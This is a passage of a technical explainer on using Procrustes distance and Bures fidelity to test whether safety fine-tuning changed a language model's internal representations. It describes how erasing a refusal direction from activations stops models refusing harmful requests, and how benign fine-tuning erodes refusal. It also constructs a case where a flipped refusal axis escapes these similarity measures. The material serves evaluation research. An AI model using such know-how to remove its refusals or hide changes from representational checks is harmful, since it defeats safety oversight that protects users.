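# Procrustes shape distance and Bures fidelity as tests of whether safety fine-tuning changed a language model's internal representations

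## What it means to compare a model with its safety-tuned version

Procrustes shape distance and Bures fidelity both measure how alike two sets of points are. Procrustes distance comes from statistics, where researchers use it to compare shapes regardless of which way each one faces. Bures fidelity comes from quantum information theory, where it measures how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) showed that the two amount to the same measurement when the points are the internal activity of neural networks. They could therefore help test whether training a language model to refuse dangerous requests changed its internal representations, and whether later training undid the change.

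### Activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. Both add their results to the stream without overwriting it. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the list's entries.

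Activations are the numbers in the stream at a given layer and token. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a Llama-type model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

To compare two models, an evaluator fixes a list of inputs, a layer and a token position, then runs every input through each model and records the activations at that point. The result for each model is an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per hidden dimension. A thousand prompts through a Llama-type model with 4,096 hidden dimensions give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. Call the matrix X for the model before fine-tuning and Y for the model after. Each row of X must come from exactly the same prompt as the corresponding row of Y. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gave the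 untuned checkpoints the tuned models' tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that only the weights differed.

Researchers usually compare representations at the last token, because no earlier token can draw on the whole input. But chat models wrap each request in a template, so it matters a good deal whether "last" means the end of the request or the end of the template, just before the answer starts.

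### What safety fine-tuning does

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so when given a question about robbing a bank, it may well continue with the steps. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's existing weights, and safety fine-tuning is the part that aims to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the result. These terms are relative, so when a company trains a finished chat model on its own data, the chat model is the base model.

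In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model to imitate them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as α times the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, plus (1 − α) times the loss on benign prompts paired with real answers. A larger α makes the model safer but may make it less useful. Leaving out the benign examples is a bad idea. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adds benign task requests because the safety data would otherwise pair short tasks almost only with refusals.

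Preference training usually comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimization as part of a standard recipe. This method trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Unlike older reinforcement learning from human feedback, it does not need a separate model to score answers. The objective compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, and a coefficient controls how far the model may move from that copy. Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

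Safety fine-tuning can update every weight or train only low-rank adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 trainable weights. B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to its base model when training begins.

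Safety data typically makes up a small share of a released chat model's training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the mix behind Olmo 3, an open model family, with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150 thousand preference pairs. The safety set CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples, compared with 302,406 from ordinary chat logs and 159,882 logic puzzles. Comparing a pretrained model with its released chat version measures the effect of all this training at once, so a large distance between the two may have nothing to do with safety.

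The effect on behaviour is still large. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used a judge model to label answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test set. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After the supervised stage of its conversational branch, the rate was 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate, and the final model's was 3.9%. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also scores the model on harmless prompts that look harmful.

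Refusal corresponds to a known direction in a chat model's activation space. To find this refusal direction, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Prompts that the model refuses differ along this direction from those it answers. The researchers computed one candidate for each layer and template position and kept the one that best controlled refusal. In 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made a model refuse a harmless request to list the health benefits of yoga.

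Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the calculation for 11 categories of refusal and finds distinct directions, with safety refusals clustering together and apart from refusals such as "I lack that capability". Still, even a handful of directions is a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space.

### Why refusal rates do not settle it

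An evaluator has two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved before and after some training. Comparing them takes more than the obvious test, which is to send both a few hundred harmful requests and count the refusals.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but starts explaining after 200 adapter steps on 1,600 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. After the same training on school maths problems, it still refuses. When refusals drop as they did with Alpaca, the model may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may draw the distinction as well as ever but refuse less. The two cases need different repairs, but the refusal rate is the same in both.

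Separating these possibilities requires a readout, a linear rule that turns activations into an answer. Here, the readout is a weighted sum of the activations, and a request counts as harmful if the sum is above a threshold. The evaluator learns a fixed readout on the base model and applies it unchanged to the tuned one, but learns a refitted readout separately for each model. Success with a refitted readout means that the information is still somewhere in the activations, while success with a fixed one means that it is still where it used to be.

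Cao and colleagues applied both readouts to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. All the training data were benign, so the results are evidence about safety wearing off, not about safety training itself. At the end of the request, the fixed readout separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, in the versions with clearly weaker refusal, the fixed readout kept a median of 38% of its original separation, and a refitted readout kept 67%. So part of the loss is information that moved, and refitting does not recover the rest. Neither readout shows that the model uses the information.

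Two models can also behave alike while differing internally. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) finished pretraining copies of one partly pretrained billion-parameter model on different text, then gave them identical supervised tuning. The copy that finished on safety text and the one that finished on web text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. After identical preference training, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy, a difference that no refusal count taken before that stage would have predicted.

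Even if two models produce identical outputs, they may compute them differently. *TuCo* (2025) gives a two-layer toy example in which the base model's state goes from 0 to h to 2h, while the tuned model's goes from 0 to 2h and stays there. Fine-tuning changed the computation even though both models end at 2h.

All of this is a reason to look at activations, but it doesn't guarantee that a distance between activation matrices will detect the right change. Defining such a distance also raises a separate problem.

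### Networks trained separately

The natural first attempt is to subtract Y from X entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This is the raw distance, ‖X − Y‖. For two networks trained separately it is close to meaningless. Suppose one network responds to a prompt with (3, 1) and another with (1, 3), only because the neuron that ended up first in one ended up second in the other. The raw distance is √8, about 2.8, and the networks do the same thing. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make the point in general: shuffling the columns of an activation matrix changes nothing of interest, yet the shuffled matrix lies at some distance from the original. ("Neuron" in this literature means any column.)

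Harvey and colleagues call such changes nuisance transformations, changes to the activations that a comparison should ignore. Shuffles certainly qualify, and there is a decent case for rotations too. As Ferrando and colleagues note, one can rotate a layer's activations in a purely linear network, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get identical outputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued against going further and ignoring every invertible linear map, including stretches. They proved that such a measure gives all full-rank matrices the same score when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, as there are here, with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts. They chose to ignore rotations, reflections and overall scale.

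Real networks are not purely linear, so their axes are not completely arbitrary. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual dimensions across separately trained language models and found an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small but appeared in all 12 pairs, and measures that ignore rotation cannot detect it.

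Five pieces of vocabulary make these measures precise.

Centring a matrix means subtracting each column's average from its entries. A column holding 1, 2 and 6 becomes −2, −1 and 3. This removes any shift that is the same for every input.

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects points without stretching them. A quarter turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the length is √10 before and after. Swapping the two entries to get (1, 3) is a reflection, so a measure that is unaffected by any orthogonal matrix is also unaffected by the order of the neurons.

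The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal: with 2 and 4 on the diagonal, it is 6.

Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. A matrix that triples widths and doubles heights has singular values 3 and 2, and rotating the result doesn't change them.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from kernel matrices. For each pair of inputs, multiply the matching entries of their centred activations and add up the products. These inner products fill an input-by-input table, K = XXᵀ for a centred X, which no rotation of X can alter. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such tables:

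CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √(Tr(K_X²) · Tr(K_Y²))

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose four inputs have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model. If the other model's activations are the same points rotated by a quarter turn or doubled in size, CKA is 1. If the other model doubles only the second coordinate, CKA is 20/√(8 × 68), about 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA to neural network research, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures. It is the main alternative to Procrustes and Bures, which use a different formula on the same centred activations.

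### A tuned model keeps its base model's coordinates

Researchers soon used these tools to compare a single network before and after further training. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) does this with CKA, which it motivates by the lack of any natural correspondence between the neurons of different networks. But two versions of the same network do have a natural correspondence. Dimension 12 of the tuned model started out as dimension 12 of the base model, and with a low-rank adapter the two models were identical at the first step of training.

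The correspondence seems mostly to survive training, though the evidence comes more from instruction tuning and narrow fine-tuning than from safety training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the numbered sub-units of the attention blocks, in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Nine of the ten strongest late heads for the behaviour under study are the same in both checkpoints, as are seven of the ten strongest early heads. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copies a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model along just 16 directions at one layer. The base model, which has 36.3% accuracy on its own, then recovers about 91–94% of the tuned model's performance. Its later layers could hardly have used those activations if fine-tuning had scrambled the coordinates.

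Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for the first few tokens of unrelated text, without first aligning the two models' representations, and averaged the differences. An AI agent with access to the average difference identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this trace, so broad safety training may not leave one as easy to read. Centring the activations would also remove the trace, because it is an average shift.

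Whether a rotation between X and Y should count as a change depends on how the rest of the model uses the activations. If fine-tuning rotated the last layer's activations but left the output head alone, the next-token scores would generally change, yet any measure that ignores rotation would report no difference. If the head rotated with the activations, the scores would stay the same. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that the head of Gemma-2-2B is virtually identical before and after instruction tuning, while that of Qwen2.5-1.5B is substantially restructured. In general, a readout can absorb a rotation only if it is refitted. The original argument for ignoring rotations was that neuron order is arbitrary, but this does not apply when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, and what should replace it is an open question.

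## The two measures and the proof that they agree

Both measures remove rotations before they compare anything, and the people who devised them wanted this for unrelated reasons.

### Shapes and quantum states

The Procrustes problem in statistics is to rotate one table of numbers until it lies as close as possible to another table about the same items. It is named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966.

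David Kendall built a theory of shape on the same idea from the 1970s on. His data were landmarks, labelled points such as fixed spots on a set of skulls, and a shape is what remains after removing position, size and orientation. Landmark 3 on one skull is always matched with landmark 3 on another. Williams and colleagues applied shape metrics to neural networks in 2021, treating each input as a landmark and the activation it produces as the landmark's position. Kendall treats mirror images as different shapes, but the network version allows reflections as well as rotations because swapping two neurons is a reflection.

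Physicists use a density matrix to describe the state of a quantum system that they know incompletely, and they want to know how reliably any measurement could tell two such states apart. Donald Bures defined a distance between states in 1969, and in 1976 Armin Uhlmann gave the formula for the overlap, or fidelity, on which that distance depends.

A density matrix is a positive semidefinite matrix with a trace of 1. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if none of its eigenvalues is negative. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix scales vectors along certain directions, its eigenvectors. A kernel matrix K = XXᵀ is always positive semidefinite, and dividing it by its trace makes the trace 1. The physicists' formulas for density matrices therefore apply to the normalized matrix unchanged, although nothing quantum happens inside a language model.

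### Finding the best rotation

Start by centring both activation matrices, and let X and Y stand for the centred versions from here on. The task is then to choose the orthogonal matrix Q that brings Y closest to X:

P(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

P is the Procrustes distance. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which is also Tr(AᵀA) for a matrix A. Expanding it here gives

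‖X − YQ‖² = Tr(XᵀX) + Tr(YᵀY) − 2 Tr(XᵀYQ)

The terms Tr(XᵀX) and Tr(YᵀY) are the sums of the squared entries of X and Y, and no rotation Q changes them. Minimizing the distance therefore means maximizing Tr(XᵀYQ).

The matrix XᵀY has one row for each neuron of the base model and one column for each neuron of the tuned model. Each entry measures how strongly the row's neuron and the column's neuron vary together across the prompts. XᵀY is the cross-covariance matrix multiplied by the number of prompts, a factor that makes no difference here.

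Any matrix splits into a rotation or reflection, a stretch and another rotation or reflection. For the cross-covariance, write this singular value decomposition as XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal and holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Moving a matrix from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

Tr(XᵀYQ) = Tr(S VᵀQU) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …

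where z₁₁, z₂₂ and so on are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQU. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. Singular values are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and Q = VUᵀ. (Williams and colleagues print UVᵀ in the statement of this result, but their proof ends with VUᵀ, and anyone writing code should use that.)

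At this best Q, the trace is simply the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Mathematicians call this sum the nuclear norm and write it ‖XᵀY‖_*. The result is

P² = Tr(XᵀX) + Tr(YᵀY) − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

There is no searching or training involved. One decomposition gives both the distance and the rotation.

Williams and colleagues also proved that P obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This holds because two alignments done in succession are themselves an alignment, though perhaps not the best one. With three checkpoints, two of the distances therefore bound the third. Suppose that safety training moved a model 0.5 from its base, and that later training on customer data moved it 0.1 from there. On those prompts, the final model must be between 0.4 and 0.6 from the base. The later training therefore did not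 return the activations to their original shape, even if it changed the model's refusals.

P depends on how large the activations are. It also grows with the number of prompts, since listing every prompt twice doubles P². To remove both effects, divide each centred matrix by its own norm before aligning. P then becomes the normalized Procrustes distance. One can also measure the angle between the two scaled matrices after alignment, which is the angular shape distance θ:

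cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖_* / √(Tr(XᵀX) · Tr(YᵀY))

The squared normalized Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the distance and the angle θ always rank pairs of models in the same order. The angle ranges from 0 to 90 degrees and reaches 90 only if no neuron in one model is correlated with any neuron in the other. Normalization discards the overall size of the representations, which affects comparisons of tuned models. The quantization experiments later in this report separate changes in size from changes in shape.

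Alignment can matter even when two networks start from the same weights. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained copies of an image classifier from the same random seed, varying only how much noise they added to the training pictures, then compared the copies on 10,000 clean pictures. After alignment, the distances followed the noise level closely enough that a linear model could predict the noise level of a copy it had not seen. Without alignment, the pattern disappeared, so the shared starting point had not been enough to keep the coordinates lined up. These networks were trained from scratch, which leaves far more room to drift than a round of fine-tuning does, so the result is only a reason to check for rotation in a tuned language model.

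### Four points

A small example has four prompts and two neurons. The base model's activations X have the rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Tuning halves the second neuron's activity, so the tuned model's activations Y have the rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Every column sums to zero, so neither matrix needs centring.

The squared entries of X add up to 10 and those of Y to 8.5. The cross-covariance XᵀY has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 8 and 1, and the nuclear norm is 9. Then

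P² = 10 + 8.5 − 2 × 9 = 0.5

and P is about 0.71. The cosine of the angular shape distance is 9/√(10 × 8.5) = 9/√85, or about 0.976, an angle of about 12.5 degrees. The best alignment here is to leave Y alone.

The leftover matrix X − YQ has one row per prompt, so an evaluator can see which prompts the distance comes from. Here the first two prompts contribute nothing and the other two contribute 0.25 each. He and colleagues use the same kind of matrix to find which pictures' representations changed most, and count this as an advantage over CKA, which offers no such breakdown.

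Rotating Y by a quarter turn gives the rows (0, 2), (0, −2), (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The raw distance rises from 0.71 to √18.5, about 4.3. The cross-covariance now has zeros on its diagonal and 8 and −1 off it. Its singular values are still 8 and 1, so the nuclear norm is still 9, and P² is still 0.5. The best Q is the rotation that undoes the quarter turn.

Swapping Y's two columns also changes nothing, but only because reflections are allowed. Kendall's version allows only rotations, so when the best alignment needs a reflection, it subtracts the smallest singular value instead of adding it. Here, that would lower the cosine to 7/√85, about 0.76. With 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the two versions give the same result, because the points leave thousands of directions empty, and flipping one of those turns a reflection into a rotation without moving any points.

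How the data are prepared can matter more than any of this. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) compares numerical representations of research articles with the same cosine and its angle, but first scales each article's vector to length 1. This suits text search, where only direction matters. Doing the same to the four points turns both (0, 1) and (0, 0.5) into (0, 1), so X and Y become identical and the distance between them is zero. Scaling a whole matrix removes only its overall size, whereas scaling every row removes the length of each prompt's vector, and a change in one of those lengths was the only difference between X and Y.

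### Fidelity and Bures distance

The other route never aligns anything. It starts from the two kernel matrices, K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. The fidelity between them is

F(K_X, K_Y) = Tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½]

Here K^½ is the matrix square root. It has the same eigenvectors as K, and its eigenvalues are the square roots of K's.

The formula is simplest when the two matrices share their eigenvectors. The fidelity is then the sum of √(λμ) over those eigenvectors, where λ and μ are the corresponding eigenvalues of the two matrices. When both matrices are scaled to a trace of 1, their eigenvalues behave like two lists of probabilities. The fidelity is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same outcome, in which case a measurement could tell the two states apart every time. The square roots in the full formula extend this to matrices whose eigenvectors differ.

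The Bures distance between kernel matrices is

B(K_X, K_Y) = √(Tr K_X + Tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y))

and normalized Bures similarity is

NBS = F(K_X, K_Y) / √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y)

In the four-point example, K_X has eigenvalues 8, 2, 0 and 0, and K_Y has eigenvalues 8, 0.5, 0 and 0. In both matrices, the eigenvalue 8 corresponds to the contrast between the first two prompts, and the smaller nonzero eigenvalue to the contrast between the last two. The eigenvectors match, so the fidelity is √(8 × 8) + √(2 × 0.5) = 9. The traces are 10 and 8.5, so B² is 0.5 and NBS is 9/√85, the same values as before. Rotating Y changes neither measure, because K_Y stays the same when (YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ.

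Some papers define fidelity as the square of the formula above. *De-Individualizing fMRI Signals via Mahalanobis Whitening and Bures Geometry* (Jacobson, Dan and colleagues, 2025) does this, but it takes the square root inside the Bures distance, so the distance is unchanged. *The Keyl-Werner algorithm is not optimal for spectrum estimation* (Pelecanos, Spilecki and colleagues, 2026) uses the unsquared form, as Harvey and colleagues do. Squaring does change the similarity score. It lowers the example's score only slightly, from 0.976 to 0.953, but it lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.49. Comparing scores from two papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

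### Why the two numbers are equal

It is no accident that both routes gave 9. Harvey and colleagues proved that for any centred X and Y,

B(K_X, K_Y) = P(X, Y) and NBS = cos θ

They note that mathematicians working on infinite-dimensional covariances had already published similar results, apparently without anyone in machine learning or neuroscience noticing.

The sizes are easy. Tr(XXᵀ) and Tr(XᵀX) both add up the squared entries of X, so the traces in the Bures formula match those in the Procrustes formula. All that is left to show is that the fidelity equals the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖_*. Consider three matrices:

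- A = XᵀYYᵀX
- B′ = XXᵀYYᵀ, which is K_X K_Y
- C = K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½

A is XᵀY times its own transpose, so the square roots of A's eigenvalues are the singular values of XᵀY, which add up to its nuclear norm. C is the matrix inside the fidelity formula, so the square roots of C's eigenvalues add up to the fidelity. If A and C have the same non-zero eigenvalues, these two sums are equal and the proof is complete.

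Suppose v is an eigenvector of A with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, so that XᵀYYᵀXv = λv. Multiply both sides on the left by X:

XXᵀYYᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv)

This makes Xv an eigenvector of B′ with the same eigenvalue, since Xv cannot be zero unless λv is also zero. Similarly, if Cz = λz, multiplying on the left by K_X^½ shows that K_X^½z is an eigenvector of B′ with eigenvalue λ. So every non-zero eigenvalue of A or C is also an eigenvalue of B′. Harvey and colleagues then compare the ranks of A and B′ to show that B′ has no other non-zero eigenvalues and repeats none of them more often. Therefore all three matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the fidelity equals the nuclear norm.

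Because the two routes give the same answer, an evaluator can use whichever takes less computation. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the kernel route uses 1,000 by 1,000 matrices and the alignment route uses a 4,096 by 4,096 cross-covariance matrix. With 100,000 prompts, each kernel matrix would have ten billion entries, while the cross-covariance matrix would stay the same size.

The eigenvalue proof shows that the numbers agree, but Uhlmann's theorem better explains why. A kernel matrix does not determine the activations behind it, because X and every rotated version of X have the same K_X. In this setting, the theorem is that the fidelity is the largest possible sum of entrywise products between activations with kernel K_X and activations with kernel K_Y. Activations with the same kernel are rotations of each other, so finding this maximum is equivalent to finding the best rotation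 Q. The fidelity formula contains no Q because it gives the maximum directly.

Physicists reach the same result by treating an incompletely known state as the visible part of a larger, fully known one. Many larger states fit, and they differ only by a rotation of the hidden part. Fidelity is the largest possible overlap between a larger state for one system and a larger state for the other. For a network, the prompts are the visible part and the neuron axes are the hidden part. Pelecanos and colleagues write the Bures distance between states ρ and σ as the minimum of ‖√ρ − √σ U‖ over all rotations U, which are complex in their case. This is the Procrustes formula with square roots of density matrices in place of activation matrices.

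### How far CKA can differ

CKA starts from the same two kernel matrices, so one might expect it to track NBS closely. In terms of the singular values of XᵀY, the two scores are

NBS = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / √(Tr K_X · Tr K_Y)

CKA = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / √(Tr(K_X²) · Tr(K_Y²))

CKA squares the terms that NBS adds, which gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most. In the four-point example, the large direction supplies 8 of the 9 units in the numerator of NBS and 64 of the 65 in that of CKA. CKA is 65/√(68 × 64.25), about 0.983, slightly higher than NBS at 0.976. Silencing the second neuron completely, so that the model no longer separates the third prompt from the fourth, lowers NBS to 0.894 but CKA only to 0.970. This difference matters to an evaluator looking for a change in a few low-variance directions, and a change in refusal might well be of this kind.

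Harvey and colleagues worked out how far apart the scores can get. Let r_X and r_Y be the ranks of the kernel matrices, meaning the number of non-zero eigenvalues in each. Then

CKA / √(r_X · r_Y) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA

The bounds are equal when the ranks are 1, but they are almost useless at realistic ranks. The centred representations of a thousand prompts can have a rank of 999, and a CKA of 0.99 then guarantees only that NBS is above 0.03. The upper bound is larger than 1, which is already the maximum possible NBS. Real pairs of models will not reach these extremes, although the algebra alone does not rule them out. In simulations with random 10 by 10 matrices, Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three.

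A much tighter relation holds if one first takes the square root of each kernel matrix and computes CKA on the results:

1 − NBS ≤ 1 − CKA(K_X^½, K_Y^½) ≤ √(1 − NBS²)

The left side follows from Uhlmann's theorem. The square roots of the two kernels are activations consistent with those kernels, so their overlap cannot exceed the maximum over all such activations. In the four-point example they attain this maximum, and this version of CKA is exactly 9/√85. Almost no papers report CKA on square roots, so the tight bounds cannot be used to convert published CKA scores.

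The two scores also come from different geometries. CKA treats kernel matrices as ordinary lists of numbers and measures straight-line distance between them. If one extends the line from K_X to K_Y in the example by its own length, the smaller eigenvalue goes from 2 at K_X to 0.5 at K_Y to −1 at the end. No activations could produce that last matrix, since a kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Paths in the Bures geometry avoid this problem because they correspond to moving the activations themselves. In the example, the second neuron's response to the third prompt goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0, which is possible. This difference matters mostly to people who optimize a network to raise its CKA score. It is not an argument against using CKA to compare two finished checkpoints, and Harvey and colleagues do not claim that the Bures geometry is better in general.

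Bures fidelity has the advantage of a corresponding distance that obeys the triangle inequality. CKA as usually reported does not obey it, but Williams and colleagues show that the arccosine of CKA, which is an angle, does.

### Bures distance on feature covariances

The Bures formula accepts any two positive semidefinite matrices of the same size, and an activation matrix X yields two kinds: the kernel matrix XXᵀ, with a row and column for each prompt, and the feature covariance XᵀX, with a row and column for each neuron. Everything so far concerned kernel matrices, but a "Bures distance between representations" reported in a paper may compare feature covariances instead, which is a different measurement.

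*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) uses feature covariances and contrasts this choice with that of Harvey and colleagues. The paper aims to follow a single network through training, so its measure doesn't need to ignore rotations of the feature axes. The measure does ignore the order of the prompts, because XᵀX sums the contributions from all of them.

The four points show both effects. The table also gives the raw cosine, the cosine of the angle between the unaligned matrices.

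| Change to X | Raw cosine | NBS, kernel matrices | NBS, feature covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second axis halved | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Second axis halved, then a quarter turn | 0 | 0.976 | 0.651 |
| Second and third prompts exchange activations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three scores agree as long as the activations are not rotated and no prompts exchange activations. The quarter turn lowers the covariance score but does not change the kernel score. Exchanging the activations of two prompts lowers the kernel score but does not change the covariance score. Suppose the second prompt asks for bomb-making instructions and the third asks for a bread recipe, and after tuning each produces the activation that the other produced before. The feature covariances before and after tuning are identical, so the distance between them is zero, and a test of safety training based on that distance would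 miss an important change.

In exchange, the covariance version does not need matched prompts. An evaluator can still use it with only summary statistics from the base model, or after running the two models on different samples of the same kind of text. It also detects rotations, which may be an advantage when the tuned model has mostly kept its base model's coordinates.

A brain imaging study shows what this version keeps and loses. Jacobson and colleagues compared scans of 959 people doing eight memory tasks, using Bures distance on matrices that record how 268 brain regions vary together. Here, brain regions correspond to neurons and moments in time correspond to prompts. They grouped the scans by distance and scored how well the groups matched the person scanned and the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.77 for the person and −0.03 for the task. The distance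 captured stable differences between people but almost nothing about what they were doing.

The distance from base to tuned model may not predict how well the tuning lasts. In Krishnagopal's experiments on small networks trained from scratch on synthetic data, the distance between the first and last checkpoints did not predict how much the representation would drift under further training. The ratio of the whole path's length to that distance did predict the drift, but computing it requires intermediate checkpoints. Whether the same holds for fine-tuned language models is unknown.

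There is a physical picture of the covariance version. Think of each model's activations as a pile of sand, and of turning one pile into the other as cheaply as possible, where moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. The square root of the lowest average cost is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the central quantity in the theory of optimal transport. If both piles are bell-shaped Gaussian clouds centred on zero, with covariances Σ_X and Σ_Y, the lowest average cost is exactly

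Tr Σ_X + Tr Σ_Y − 2F(Σ_X, Σ_Y)

which is the squared Bures distance. Hence the name Bures–Wasserstein, which *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) uses for it. That work adopts the distance as a check on another measure because it penalizes mismatches in both orientation and scale. Nothing in the transport problem obliges a grain to end up anywhere in particular, so any prompt's activation can pair with any other's. That is why the identity of the prompts drops out.

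Harvey and colleagues point out that the kernel version can also be interpreted as optimal transport between Gaussians. These Gaussians have one dimension per prompt, so each point being moved represents one neuron's responses to all the prompts. The optimal plan matches up neurons and keeps each prompt paired with itself.

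## Constructed changes that the measures catch or miss

Procrustes distance and Bures fidelity ignore shifts, rotations and reflections of a set of activations, and the normalized versions also ignore changes in its overall size. Harvey and colleagues treat all of these changes as irrelevant, which is reasonable for two networks trained separately. Between a base model and its tuned version, such a change is irrelevant only if everything that uses the activations has changed to match, including the later layers, the output head and any readout that an evaluator fitted on the base model. If those stay the same, a rotation or a shift can change every answer the model gives.

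### A flipped refusal axis

An invented example has four prompts and a layer with two dimensions. The first dimension is a refusal axis, with harmful prompts at +1 and harmless ones at −1. The model refuses whenever this value is positive. The second dimension separates chemistry prompts from cooking prompts. Tuning reverses the sign of the first dimension and leaves the second unchanged.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
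|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Harmful, cooking | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Harmless, chemistry | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Harmless, cooking | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) |

With a fixed readout, every decision reverses. The model now helps with the poison and refuses the bread recipe.

The cross-covariance has −4 and 16 on its diagonal, so its singular values are 4 and 16 and its nuclear norm is 20. The squared entries of each matrix also add up to 20. The squared Procrustes distance is therefore P² = 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0, and normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is exactly 1. CKA is also 1 because the two kernel matrices are identical. The raw distance is 4 and the raw cosine is 0.6.

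Adding more prompts would not help the measures detect the sign flip. Forbidding reflections, as Kendall did, would not help either, because a real layer has spare dimensions, and flipping one of them as well turns the reflection into a rotation. A refitted readout would also miss the change, because it would learn the opposite sign and score perfectly.

The effect of the sign flip on the model's behaviour depends on the later layers. If a positive value still leads to refusal there, the model has changed about as badly as a safety-tuned model can. If the later layers flipped as well, the model behaves as it did before. The activations at this layer are the same in both cases.

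### When a transformer can absorb a rotation

A transformer can absorb any rotation or reflection of its residual stream if all its weights take part. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this and built a compression method on it. Choose any orthogonal matrix Q and change the weights as follows:

- The embedding matrix, which gives each token its first activations, becomes W_embd Q.
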